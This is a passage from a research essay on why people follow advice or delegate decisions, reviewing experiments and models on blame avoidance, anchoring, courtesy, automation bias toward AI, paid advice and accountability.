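The researchers also varied who could take over the choice. Participants generally preferred a coworker with relevant expertise. But when all the options were unappealing, they handed the choice to anyone who could take responsibility for it, expert or not. They were less willing to delegate if they would still be officially responsible for the result. They also avoided delegating to people of lower status, no matter who was officially responsible, because they expected to be blamed anyway.

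The researchers found no similar increase in flipping a coin or postponing the decision, though both would let people escape making an unpleasant choice for others. A coin can't take responsibility, and a person who postpones a decision still has to make it later. This is probably the best evidence in the set that people were trying to avoid blame and didn't simply dislike choosing, because a coin would have spared them the choice just as well as a colleague.

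### Choices people make for themselves

A year later, Steffel and Williams (2017) asked in *Delegating Decisions* whether people also delegate when nobody else is affected. They began with a pilot study to check that delegation makes people feel less responsible. They asked 196 people to imagine disliking an ice cream that they had chosen themselves, or one that a server called Jenny had chosen at their request. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their own responsibility 5.9 when they had chosen and 4.5 when Jenny had. Their rating of Jenny's responsibility rose from 1.7 to 3.3. So people expected to feel less responsible when they delegated, but they still held themselves more responsible than Jenny for the choice she had made.

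Eight experiments followed. The researchers reasoned that people expect more regret when a choice is difficult, because they are more likely to wish afterwards that they had chosen differently. They therefore made choices harder in several ways and counted how many people delegated. Six of the experiments give directly comparable percentages:

| Choice | Participants | What made it harder | Delegated the easy version | Delegated the hard version |
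|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones to keep | 366 | Two similar pairs | 11% | 28% |
| Jelly bean to taste | 200 | 25 flavours, not 5 | 17% | 28% |
| Neck surgery (imagined) | 296 | Medical jargon | 20% | 38% |
| New doctor (imagined) | 815 | A trade-off between two important features | 29% | 44% |
| Film to rent (imagined) | 403 | Two films the person liked about equally | 44% | 66% |
| Ice cream (imagined) | 590 | Two flavours the person liked about equally | 32% | 42% |

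The jelly bean result was only marginally significant, but the pattern is consistent. People also delegated no more often when the choice of doctor would bind them for a year than when they could switch freely, so they weren't just delegating decisions that didn't seem worth the effort. This result also counts slightly against the regret explanation, because people should regret a mistake more if it lasts a year. However, people rated the two versions as similarly important (4.9 and 4.6 on a seven-point scale).

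The film experiment tested whether people delegate to get a better decision. Participants ranked ten foreign films and then learned that only two were available. A friend who had seen either both films or neither offered to pick one. Participants delegated more often to the friend who had seen the films (68%) than to the friend who hadn't (42%). But difficulty increased delegation by about the same amount in both cases, from 57% to 79% with the knowledgeable friend and from 30% to 54% with the other one. Steffel and Williams conclude that people delegate hard choices to avoid responsibility rather than to get better insight.

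That conclusion is a bit too strong. A different group rated the relevant expertise of the friend who had seen neither film at 3.75 out of 7, well above the bottom of the scale. A friend may know your taste without having seen the film. And if you like two films about equally, even a weak hint about which is better should be enough to decide between them, so somebody who only wanted the better film would also rely on friends more when the choice was close. The surgery experiment has a similar weakness, because a patient who struggles with the jargon has good reason to trust the doctor's judgment over their own.

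Steffel and Williams looked at regret more directly in an experiment that asked 823 people how strongly they would prefer Jenny to choose their ice cream. Participants then rated how much regret (for instance, wanting to kick themselves) and disappointment they would expect to feel if they chose badly on their own. People can be disappointed by any bad outcome, but they regret only the ones they feel responsible for. When the analysis included both feelings, only regret directly predicted delegation. If participants had been delegating only to get nicer ice cream, disappointment should have predicted it just as well.

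The regret effect was small, though. The confidence interval for the path from a harder choice through felt difficulty and regret to delegation ran from 0.003 to 0.04, compared with 0.18 to 0.41 for the path through felt difficulty alone. Most of the effect of difficulty therefore had nothing to do with the regret people reported. Participants also rated their regret after saying whether they would delegate, so some may have been explaining an answer they had already given. Anticipated regret probably contributed, but this experiment doesn't show that it was the main reason.

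An experiment that paid real money had similar results. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2023) had almost 600 people either choose between lotteries themselves or delegate the choice to an earlier investor, after seeing how several of these "experts" had performed. A surprisingly large share delegated even trivial choices, which Freer and colleagues take as a sign of blame shifting. More people delegated complex choices, so some probably also wanted to save effort.

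Freer and colleagues argue by elimination. A trivial choice takes no skill and hardly any effort, so they conclude that people want somebody else to have made it. This argument holds only if they have considered every plausible alternative. If participants were avoiding blame, it must have been mostly self-blame, because they were choosing for themselves.

### How a recommendation changes a choice without changing a belief

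McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model in which an algorithm's advice can influence decisions through belief, blame, or both. The decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For example, a doctor can order a test (safe) or send the patient home (risky), and a judge can jail a defendant (safe) or release them (risky). The two possible errors are needless caution, which carries a loss of *c*<sub>I</sub>, and taking a risk that ends in harm, which carries a loss of *c*<sub>II</sub>.

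1. The decision-maker believes that the chance of harm is *p*. Taking the risk has an expected loss of *p* × *c*<sub>II</sub>, and playing safe has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>I</sub>.

2. Without a recommendation, the decision-maker takes the risk if its expected loss is no larger than that of playing safe. Rearranging the inequality gives a threshold for the chance of harm:

   *p* ≤ *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>)

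3. Suppose the algorithm recommends the safe action. If the decision-maker takes the risk anyway and harm follows, they suffer an extra loss of Δ<sub>II</sub>, the deviation penalty. Harm now costs them *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>II</sub>, so the threshold falls to

   *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>II</sub>)

4. If the algorithm recommends the risky action, the penalty applies to needless caution. Playing safe when there was no danger now costs *c*<sub>I</sub> + Δ<sub>I</sub>, and the threshold rises to

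   (*c*<sub>I</sub> + Δ<sub>I</sub>) / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>I</sub>)

For example, suppose needless caution carries a loss of 1 and harm a loss of 4. Without a recommendation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 15% risk sends the patient home, because the expected loss is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, compared with 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for ordering the test. Then the hospital installs an algorithm, which recommends testing this patient. A deviation penalty of 5 raises the loss from harm to 9 if the doctor ignores the recommendation. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, and the expected loss from sending the patient home rises to 0.15 × 9 = 1.35. The doctor now orders the test, but still believes the risk is 15%.

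McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why such a penalty might exist. One is institutional. Doctors who face a malpractice claim have to show that they followed accepted practice, and a hiring manager whose new employee performs badly will find the hire harder to justify if the pre-employment test advised against it. The penalty for taking a risk against advice is likely to be larger than the penalty for being too careful, because needless caution is hard to see. Nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have behaved well or that a rejected applicant would have been excellent.

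The other reason is psychological and applies even when nobody else sees the decision. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and they judge both against a reference point. If the recommended action becomes that reference point, doing worse than it feels like a loss, and doing better feels like a gain, which counts for less. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a person who weights losses λ times as heavily as gains will choose exactly as if they faced a deviation penalty of (λ − 1) times the original cost of the error. A penalty of 5 on a cost of 4 corresponds to a λ of 2.25, which is about the strength of loss aversion in the classic psychological estimates. A doctor working alone could therefore behave like the one in the example.

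The formulas include only penalties for deviating from the advice, although McLaughlin and Spiess mention that a doctor may feel more justified in taking a risk when the algorithm agrees. This cover can easily be added by reducing the doctor's loss from an error made while following the advice. If a "risky" recommendation reduces the doctor's loss from harm by 2, from 4 to 2, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. The doctor will now send home a patient with a 30% risk, because the doctor expects to lose less if the patient is harmed, even though the patient would suffer just as much as before.

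| Recommendation | What changes for the decision-maker | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Safe | Harm costs 5 more (deviation penalty) | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Safe | Needless caution costs 0.5 less (cover) | 0.5/4.5 = 0.11 |
| Risky | Needless caution costs 1 more (deviation penalty) | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Risky | Harm costs 2 less (cover) | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Cover and deviation penalties can produce the same threshold, as the last two rows show. A small amount of cover can also have a large effect. An excuse that removes half the cost of a needless test makes the doctor almost as cautious as a penalty larger than the harm.

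### Why a choice can't show the motive

A choice depends on a belief and a threshold, and advice may change either. When the doctor in the example orders the test, the threshold may have fallen below 15%, or the believed risk may have risen above 20%. Watching the doctor treat many patients doesn't show which of these happened.

The reason is easiest to see in odds, meaning the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. A risk of 20% is odds of 0.25. In these terms, the doctor takes the risk if the odds of harm are at most *c*<sub>I</sub>/*c*<sub>II</sub>, which is 1/4 here. A doctor who believes a warning multiplies the odds by some number *e*, which is larger the better the evidence. A doctor who fears blame multiplies the cost of harm by *b* = 1 + Δ<sub>II</sub>/*c*<sub>II</sub>. With both in play, the doctor takes the risk only if

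original odds × *e* × *b* ≤ *c*<sub>I</sub> / *c*<sub>II</sub>

The choice depends on *e* and *b* only through their product. Take three doctors who get the same warnings:

- **Dr Adams** thinks the warnings are worthless (*e* = 1) but expects a deviation penalty of 5, so *b* = 2.25.
- **Dr Brown** has no fear of blame (*b* = 1) but thinks a warning is decent evidence, with *e* = 2.25.
- **Dr Clark** believes the warnings a little and fears blame a little, with both numbers at 1.5.

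The product is 2.25 for all three. After a warning about a patient with a 15% risk, Adams still thinks the risk is 15% but now has a threshold of 10%. Brown keeps the threshold of 20% but now thinks the risk is 28%. Both order the test, and so does Clark. All three would also make the same choice for any other patient with a warning, whatever the original risk. As long as the costs and the strength of the warnings stay the same, a researcher who knew what the doctors believed before each warning still couldn't tell them apart by their choices, however many were recorded.

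The same holds for high rates of agreement between people and machines. If doctors follow 90% of an algorithm's recommendations, they may trust it, fear blame for overriding it, or both. To separate these motives, a researcher has to measure what people believe after the advice, or find a case where only one of them changed, as happened when Kentucky's bail judges saw the same predictions with and without recommendations.

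### What fear of blame costs

The three doctors make the same choices, but they aren't equally good for an employer. If the warnings are worthless, Brown is mistaken about the evidence and Adams is knowingly giving patients unnecessary tests. Suppose 100 patients each have a 15% risk, and Adams judges this correctly but tests them all anyway. The average loss is 85 (85 needless tests at 1 each), compared with 60 if they had all been sent home (15 harmed patients at 4 each).

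People who follow advice to avoid blame waste their own knowledge. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the human and the algorithm each have private information. A court judge, for example, hears the defendant answer questions, while the algorithm draws on a large database of past cases. Combining the two should give better decisions than either alone. But a judge who fears being penalized for overruling the algorithm will follow it in many cases despite learning something at the hearing that suggested it was wrong. As the penalty grows, the judge overrules the algorithm only when almost certain, and the information from the hearing stops affecting most decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in their model a larger penalty can never improve the average result, and that a recommendation can be worse than none.

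Fear of blame does more harm when the advice is poor. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the decision-maker and the algorithm each receive a different random number between 0 and 1, and harm follows if the numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends caution when its own number is above one half. With the loss values used above, the average loss is 0.40 for a decision-maker working alone and 0.20 for one who gets recommendations and doesn't fear blame. A deviation penalty of 5 after recommendations of caution raises the 0.20 only to 0.206, and an unlimited penalty would raise it to 0.225. But if the algorithm recommended caution every time, its advice would contain no information, and the same penalty of 5 would raise the loss from 0.40 to 0.425. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding the recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain.

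The model's proof that fear of blame is wasteful also assumes that people otherwise interpret recommendations correctly and weigh the two kinds of error as the organisation would want. Real people often don't. If a doctor should give a warning an *e* of 2.25 but is overconfident and gives it only 1.5, a blame factor of 1.5 makes up the difference exactly, and the doctor chooses as well as a perfect believer. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge a similar effect for costs: when the decision-maker cares too little about one kind of error, pressure to follow the algorithm may improve decisions, even though some private information is lost.

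### Delegating a choice and taking advice

The main objection to this case is that its best experiments are about delegation, not advice. People who delegate could plausibly feel less responsible for a choice because they no longer make it, whereas people who take advice still make the final decision. Steffel's results give the objection some support, because participants were less willing to delegate when they would remain officially responsible, as a doctor who follows an algorithm usually does. Handing a choice to Jenny lowered people's sense of responsibility only from 5.9 to 4.5, so merely asking her opinion should presumably lower it less.

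Steffel and Williams cautiously expect that many of the things that prompt people to delegate also prompt them to seek advice. But the shared benefits they name are extra information and reassurance, which are both closer to belief in the advice than to protection from blame.

Still, the two are more alike than the objection assumes. In the film experiment, people who "delegated" agreed to ask a friend which film to rent and then rent it. In another experiment by Steffel and Williams, 132 students imagined shopping for tea, and some of them could tell a shop assistant which teas they were considering and buy whichever one the assistant recommended. When there were 30 teas to choose from, 86% of students with this option bought a tea, compared with 37% without it. In both experiments, people agreed in advance to follow a recommendation, which is not very different from a doctor ordering every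 scan the software suggests. The tea result can't show why students did so, since the assistant may also have known more about tea.

People who keep the final decision may also have more reason to protect themselves than people who delegate it. If they reject advice and harm follows, they look worse than if nobody had advised them. People who delegate don't face this deviation penalty, because they can no longer overrule the delegate's judgment. Advice may therefore protect people from blame less than delegation does, while exposing them to more blame if they disagree. This would matter most for doctors and others who never asked for the advice, because an unrequested warning in the file exposes them to blame they wouldn't otherwise have faced.

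The findings of the delegation experiments may not extend to machines, however. Participants handed their choices to people who could take responsibility, and showed no similar interest in flipping a coin. An algorithm uses far more information than a coin flip, but it can't be sued, fired or made to feel sorry, so it may be a poor choice for people who want an advisor to take the blame. The deviation penalty doesn't depend on whether the advisor can be held responsible, because a patient's family can ask why the doctor ignored a warning whether it came from a colleague or a computer.

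## Courtesy, anchoring and saved effort as further explanations

People may move towards advice because they are too polite to reject it, because a number has pulled their estimate towards it, or because accepting it is less work than checking it. None of these reasons requires much faith in the advice or any fear of blame. A researcher who shows that a doctor followed an algorithm without believing it therefore can't conclude from that alone that the doctor wanted protection from blame. Freer and colleagues drew a similar conclusion when they inferred blame shifting from the fact that people delegated even trivial choices.

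### Courtesy

Advice is often a favour, and ignoring it completely can seem rude. In Harvey and Fischer's study, experienced participants took some advice even from novices, and the researchers thought that people might want to avoid seeming rude. According to Treffenstädt's *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (2017), Harvey and Fischer assumed that people take at least a token amount of advice because advisors who feel neglected may stop offering it. Other psychologists describe an unspoken contract in which the advisor makes an effort and expects the decision-maker to use some of the advice.

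Courtesy explains small weights on advice better than large ones. Someone whose own estimate is 100, and who thinks the advice of 140 is worthless, might write down 104 to avoid snubbing the advisor, but would be unlikely to write down 140. Courtesy also applies less easily to yes-or-no choices, because a doctor deciding whether to order a scan can't follow the advice only slightly.

Advisors may mind less than people fear when others don't fully follow their advice. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology had participants answer trivia questions, such as the distance between two cities, with advice from another participant. The advisors wanted people to use their advice "just right", neither too little nor too much. A decision-maker who doesn't know this could still take advice out of politeness.

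Politeness to a program is harder to explain, because a program can't take offence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models ask follow-up questions and express empathy. People may respond out of habit, as they would to a person who did the same. Or the courtesy may be meant for someone else, such as the colleague who built the software or persuaded the hospital to buy it.

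There is little evidence that either effect changes how much weight people give to a machine's advice. In four experiments, Hütter and Fiedler (*Advice taking under uncertainty*, 2019) found that describing the source of the advice as a human or a computer made no difference. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's. Courtesy alone would produce the opposite result, but greater faith in the algorithm could have hidden a small effect of courtesy. Neither study used a conversational chatbot, so courtesy could still matter there.

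These experiments were poorly suited to detecting courtesy anyway. Treffenstädt notes that the "advisor" in many laboratory studies is a series of numbers from a computer or an earlier experiment, so participants have nobody to offend.

If courtesy matters, people should give advice more weight when the advisor will find out what they did with it, even if the advisor has no power over them and nobody else will know. A researcher could test this by comparing a chatbot that sees the user's final answer with one that closes before the user answers. Someone who follows the advice only because they believe it, or only because they fear blame from a boss or a patient, would act the same way in both cases.

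### Anchoring

Anchoring can pull people's estimates toward a number even if the number is more or less random, so it could explain why people take advice they have no reason to believe.

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) tested this in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, using four judge-advisor experiments with numerical estimates. They described some of the advice to participants as useless. Anyone who believed this should have given the advice a weight of 0, but participants systematically moved towards it. Some might have used it deliberately, perhaps because they suspected it was worth something, but the shift remained when the researchers controlled for deliberate use. The pull from anchoring also didn't depend on how good the advice was.

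An earlier dissertation by Schultze (2010), *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, used an even less credible source. Participants saw numbers that a computer had supposedly generated at random, and were told that the numbers had no validity. They still gave them some weight. Schultze's explanation is partly that people misjudge how valid the numbers are, and partly that they can't help testing them. Someone who sees the number 140 asks whether the answer could be 140, and mainly recalls facts that fit. Those facts are then easier to remember when making the final estimate.

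If anchoring pulls people equally toward good and bad advice, it affects some results more than others. If it added 0.1 (an invented figure) to every weight, a person who meant to give a good advisor a weight of 0.4 and a useless one 0 would give them 0.5 and 0.1. The difference is still 0.4, so anchoring doesn't undermine experiments that compare one source with another. But the weight on any single advisor makes people look more trusting than they are. Yaniv's students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, and on this assumption they would have intended only 0.17.

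Anchoring also makes it harder to measure belief. When people write down a number they don't believe out of politeness or fear, a researcher could detect this by asking for their private best guess. Anchoring changes the private guess too, so the two answers may match even though the person didn't regard the advice as evidence.

Confidence may be a better clue to whether people believe advice. Hütter and Fiedler presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. People gave the anchors less weight but still moved their estimates towards them. How far they moved was related to their confidence only when the number was presented as advice, which suggests that they didn't consider the anchors informative. By this test, the gain in confidence that Logg and colleagues found after people received an algorithm's advice suggests that they believed it.

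People also have trouble ignoring advice that is bad for a reason they could work out. In *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice*, participants estimated health risks using experts' figures and saw sketches of the samples behind them. Advice from seriously biased samples strongly affected their estimates, even when they thought it was invalid and after a full debriefing. Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter found something similar in *Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm combining advice taking*, where 159 people estimated the cost of building a house from valid and invalid price quotations. Participants took in the invalid prices and tried to correct for them later, rather than simply setting them aside.

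Moving toward a suggested number is not always a mistake. Jason Collins, an economist who blogs about behavioural science, argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that it makes sense to start with the price of the house next door when deciding what to offer for a similar one. In the experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.51, and more when they were short of time. The study treats this as anchoring, but 0.51 is also about the right weight for anyone who thinks the AI is as accurate as they are.

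The clearest test of anchoring is to show people, in private, a number they know is random. Anchoring predicts that their estimates will still move towards it. Belief predicts no movement because the number contains no information, and blame avoidance predicts none because nobody could blame them for ignoring it. Schultze's experiments came close to this test, and they are good evidence that anchoring is real. An alert that gives a 20% risk may anchor a doctor's estimate, but anchoring can't explain why a doctor follows advice that contains no number, such as "order a scan".

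### Saved effort and automation bias

Checking advice takes time, and whether it is worth doing depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong, how likely a check is to catch the error, and how much the error would cost. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and each error costs £50, then a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × £50 = £2 on average. If the time a check takes is worth £3 to the person, they do better to accept the advice without checking it. If someone else pays for the error, the person may accept advice they think is quite poor.

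People who accept machine advice without checking it are often said to show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The definition doesn't specify a motive. Ibrahim and colleagues list trust, saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system, and think that overreliance usually arises without any intention to offload responsibility. Raees and Papangelis (2026) add in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

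*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of saved effort. In the study, 2,784 people compared greenhouse gas figures, which an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, with the tables in those reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, including the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong to reject it, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The extra work didn't make the suggestions better or expose anyone to more blame, but people who had to do it rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors, though they also rejected fewer correct figures by mistake.

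The effect was small, and Beck and colleagues call it a weak tendency. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it. Laziness also can't explain most of the mistakes. Participants spent nearly a minute on each screen. They caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. So many apparently checked and still got it wrong. People with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptics did, which fits belief in the advice better than saved effort.

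Some recent experiments with chatbots found much larger effects. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) coined "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved reasoning problems and could consult an AI that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some correctly and others incorrectly. According to *The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter's summary of the research, people consulted the AI on more than half the problems. Their accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell about 15 points below the baseline when it was wrong.

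Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could say they didn't know. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI, but only 6% when they could consult it. Across the experiments, when nothing was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it only 9.2%.

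Saving effort doesn't seem to explain the copying, because participants who asked the AI and copied its answer did slightly more work than they had to. They could have answered "I don't know" or left the box blank. They also seem to have believed what they copied, since in the third experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

Deferring to the AI could have been sensible even though its answers were usually wrong, because participants didn't know they were. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been. But several stronger models the researchers tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so a participant used to such models could reasonably have expected good answers. The experiments show how readily people accept a plausible answer, but not that they do so to save effort.

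Other groups accept wrong advice much less often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the United States Military Academy followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases and members of the public in 9.0%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI led medical experts to replace a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. This slightly understates the risk, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right. The AI corrected an expert's mistake in only 29 cases.

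Part of the difference may be that experts have more reason to check the advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it used experts working on tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine with it used online workers with no stake in the task. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. But experts also know more, so they may simply be better at spotting errors.

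If people accept advice to save effort, they should accept more of it when it becomes harder to check or reject, even if the advisor is no better and nobody is watching. They should reject more when rejecting becomes the easier option. Neither belief nor blame avoidance predicts this. The motives are harder to separate in most workplaces. In EAGLE, for example, a doctor might have ordered the scan to avoid blame or to stop the reminder emails.

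The table compares the predictions of all five explanations, assuming that everything else stays the same.

| Explanation | What should increase the weight on advice | Effect of a number that people know is random and see in private |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Evidence that the advisor is accurate | None |
| Blame avoidance | More blame or regret for going against the advice, or less for following it | None |
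| Courtesy | The advisor will learn what the decision-maker did | None |
| Anchoring | Seeing the number at all | Estimates move toward it |
| Saved effort | Advice that is harder to check or reject | None, if ignoring it takes no extra work |

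## How stakes, price and accountability change the weight given to advice

Researchers can study why people follow advice by keeping the advice the same and changing the circumstances, such as how much a mistake matters, what the advice cost, or who will ask about the decision. If people then give the advice a different weight, something other than its quality must have caused the change.

### Important judgments

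In *Taking Advice*, an early study with human advisors, Harvey and Fischer gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others. Participants then took a test without feedback, but with access to advice. They took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the gap in experience, which suggests that they wanted to improve their judgments. The experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments as on others. Harvey and Fischer concluded that these people were sharing responsibility where an error would be serious.

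When a mistake costs more, people also have more reason to be accurate, so a wish to be right might explain the doubling too. At first sight it can't. The formula for the most accurate weight contains only the two error variances, and making every error six times as costly doesn't change it. But people usually give advice less weight than would be best, and higher stakes could correct this. Suppose a person dislikes giving up their own opinion, and the dislike grows with the weight on advice as *kw*². If *s* stands for how much an error matters, the person chooses the weight that minimises

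*s*[*w*²*V*<sub>adv</sub> + (1 − *w*)²*V*<sub>own</sub>] + *kw*²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*w* = *sV*<sub>own</sub> / (*s*(*V*<sub>own</sub> + *V*<sub>adv</sub>) + *k*)

With both variances at 100 and *k* at 300 (invented figures), the weight is 0.2 when *s* is 1 and 0.4 when *s* is 6. Someone who cares only about accuracy and their own pride could therefore also give advice twice as much weight on important questions. As the stakes rise further, the weight approaches the most accurate value, here 0.5, without exceeding it. A weight above that value would be better evidence of shared responsibility, provided the person had judged the advisor's accuracy correctly.

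Participants got no feedback during the test session, so they couldn't find out which of their important judgments had gone wrong and had less to regret. This also counts a little against Harvey and Fischer's interpretation. I think the doubling is a real effect of stakes, but either motive could explain it.

Bad advice is a better test of the two explanations because, when the stakes rise, someone who wants to be right should rely less on advice they doubt, whereas someone who wants to share the responsibility should rely on it more. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues varied the stakes on film questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while others had no money at stake.

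Participants asked the AI for help less often when money was at stake. In one experiment they asked 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, and in another, which reminded them of the payment before every question, they asked 4.5 times instead of 5.3. In the last experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically, and money still doubled the share of correct answers, from 7% to 14%. People without the AI got 27% right with or without money at stake. The money therefore seems to have made people more willing to overrule the AI, not simply better at film trivia.

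These results favour the wish to be accurate as an explanation, although most of the overreliance remained. Paid participants who saw the AI's answers still did only about half as well as people who never saw them. Losing ten cents in an anonymous survey also isn't much like facing a complaint. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know what effect larger stakes or a threat to people's reputations would have.

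*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI advice partly because the usual design of AI-assisted decisions gives them the wrong incentives. If so, an organisation could change how its staff use the software by changing what it rewards, even if their trust in the software stays the same.

### Advice that costs money

Organisations often pay a lot for advice, and an employee may find it awkward to ignore an expensive system. The best-known experiments on price are in Gino's *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (2008). The task, much like Yaniv's, used dates from American history and advice from randomly chosen earlier participants. People knew where the advice came from and that paid advice was no better than free advice.

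| Experiment | Who received advice | Weight on free advice | Weight on paid advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 students, $4 for 15 questions | Those who chose to | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 88 people, $4 for 15 questions | Everyone | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 84 people, $1 for 10 questions | Those who chose to | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 84 people, $2 for 10 questions | Those who chose to | 0.47 | 0.65 |

In the first experiment, 95% of the students accepted free advice but only 56% bought it. The buyers might have been people who valued advice more to begin with. Gino checked this by looking only at the buyers, who gave free advice a weight of about 0.4 and paid advice a weight of more than 0.7. In the second experiment nobody had a choice, which removes the problem. In the third, people first said whether they wanted advice, and a coin toss then decided whether they had to pay for it.

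Paying for advice didn't bring people closer to the best weight, which was about 0.5 in these experiments. In the first two, they gave free advice slightly too little weight and paid advice clearly too much.

Gino attributes the effect to sunk costs. On this account, people use advice they have paid for because ignoring it would feel like wasting the money, even though they can't get it back either way. The main evidence is that people who had paid $2 gave the advice more weight than people who had paid $1.

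That evidence is weaker than it looks. The $2 group also gave more weight to the advice than the $1 group when the coin toss gave it to them for free (0.47 against 0.38, a marginally significant difference). The higher price may have put off everyone except those who particularly wanted advice. If sunk costs were responsible, paying should have increased the weight more at $2 than at $1, but the increases (0.18 at $2 and 0.13 at $1) were not reliably different.

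People might also take a high price as a sign of quality. Gino rejects this because participants rated how accurate each piece of advice was, and their ratings had almost no relation to the weight they gave it (a correlation of 0.02). That would mean people gave advice they considered accurate no more weight than advice they considered wrong, which conflicts with most other research on advice. The ratings may have been a poor measure of what participants believed. If so, they can't rule out that people gave expensive advice more weight because they believed it was better.

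The data are also in question. Gino, later a professor at Harvard Business School, was accused in 2021 of fabricating data in at least four studies, which Gino denies. The journal *Psychological Science* withdrew two of Gino's papers at Harvard's request (Fortune, 2023), and colleagues then began to examine Gino's other work (O'Grady (2023), in *Honesty papers retracted for data 'discrepancies'*). Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of Gino's claims against the university, but stressed that the ruling did not decide whether Gino had committed misconduct (Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one claim.

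The advice experiments are not part of that dispute, which concerns papers from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020 (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). But nobody else has vouched for their data. The Many Co-Authors project asked Gino's 143 co-authors where the data for their joint papers came from. Its page for the 2008 paper, *Living #136*, has a space for an author's statement, which is empty. Gino was the paper's only author, so the project had no co-author to ask about it.

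There doesn't seem to be an independent replication. Gino describes two earlier studies, by Sniezek and colleagues (2004) and Patt and colleagues (2006), in which people who committed money to an advisor beforehand also took more advice. Those advisors were experts, though, so the payment may have made their expertise more believable.

In a later experiment with a rather different result, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018, *When Good Advice is Ignored*) gave 1,500 people advice that would have raised their chance of winning a bonus. About a quarter ignored it. People followed good advice less often when the adviser was relatively highly paid. They were also less likely to follow it if they were prone to the sunk-cost fallacy, perhaps because they treated the effort they had put into their own answer as a sunk cost. The experiment varied what the adviser earned, not what the participant had paid, so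 it isn't a failed replication, but it does show that expensive advice isn't always more persuasive.

Even a solid price effect would be weak evidence about blame. People may respond to price because they infer quality from it, which is epistemic deference, or because they hate waste and want to justify an earlier purchase. The second motive is close to anticipated regret but concerns the money rather than the outcome of the decision. Neither is responsibility shifting. In a hospital, the doctor who uses the software usually hasn't paid for it. The manager who bought it might ask why the doctor keeps ignoring it, which would be a deviation penalty. To detect such a penalty, a researcher could have somebody else pay for the advice and compare decisions that the buyer will see with decisions that the buyer won't.

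### Accountability to an audience

The most influential account of how accountability affects thinking comes from the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock. Sluga explains in the dissertation *Hour of Judgment* that their model emphasises two motives. People want the approval of whoever will judge them, and they want to avoid mental effort. What they do depends on what they know about the audience and when they learn they will have to answer to it.

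People who know what their audience thinks can easily win approval by agreeing with it. If they don't know, the safest preparation is to look for weaknesses in their own position before somebody else does. Tetlock showed both reactions by asking people to take a position on controversial social issues. Participants who knew the audience's views shifted their answers towards them, while those who didn't wrote down more complex thoughts in private and considered more sides of the question.

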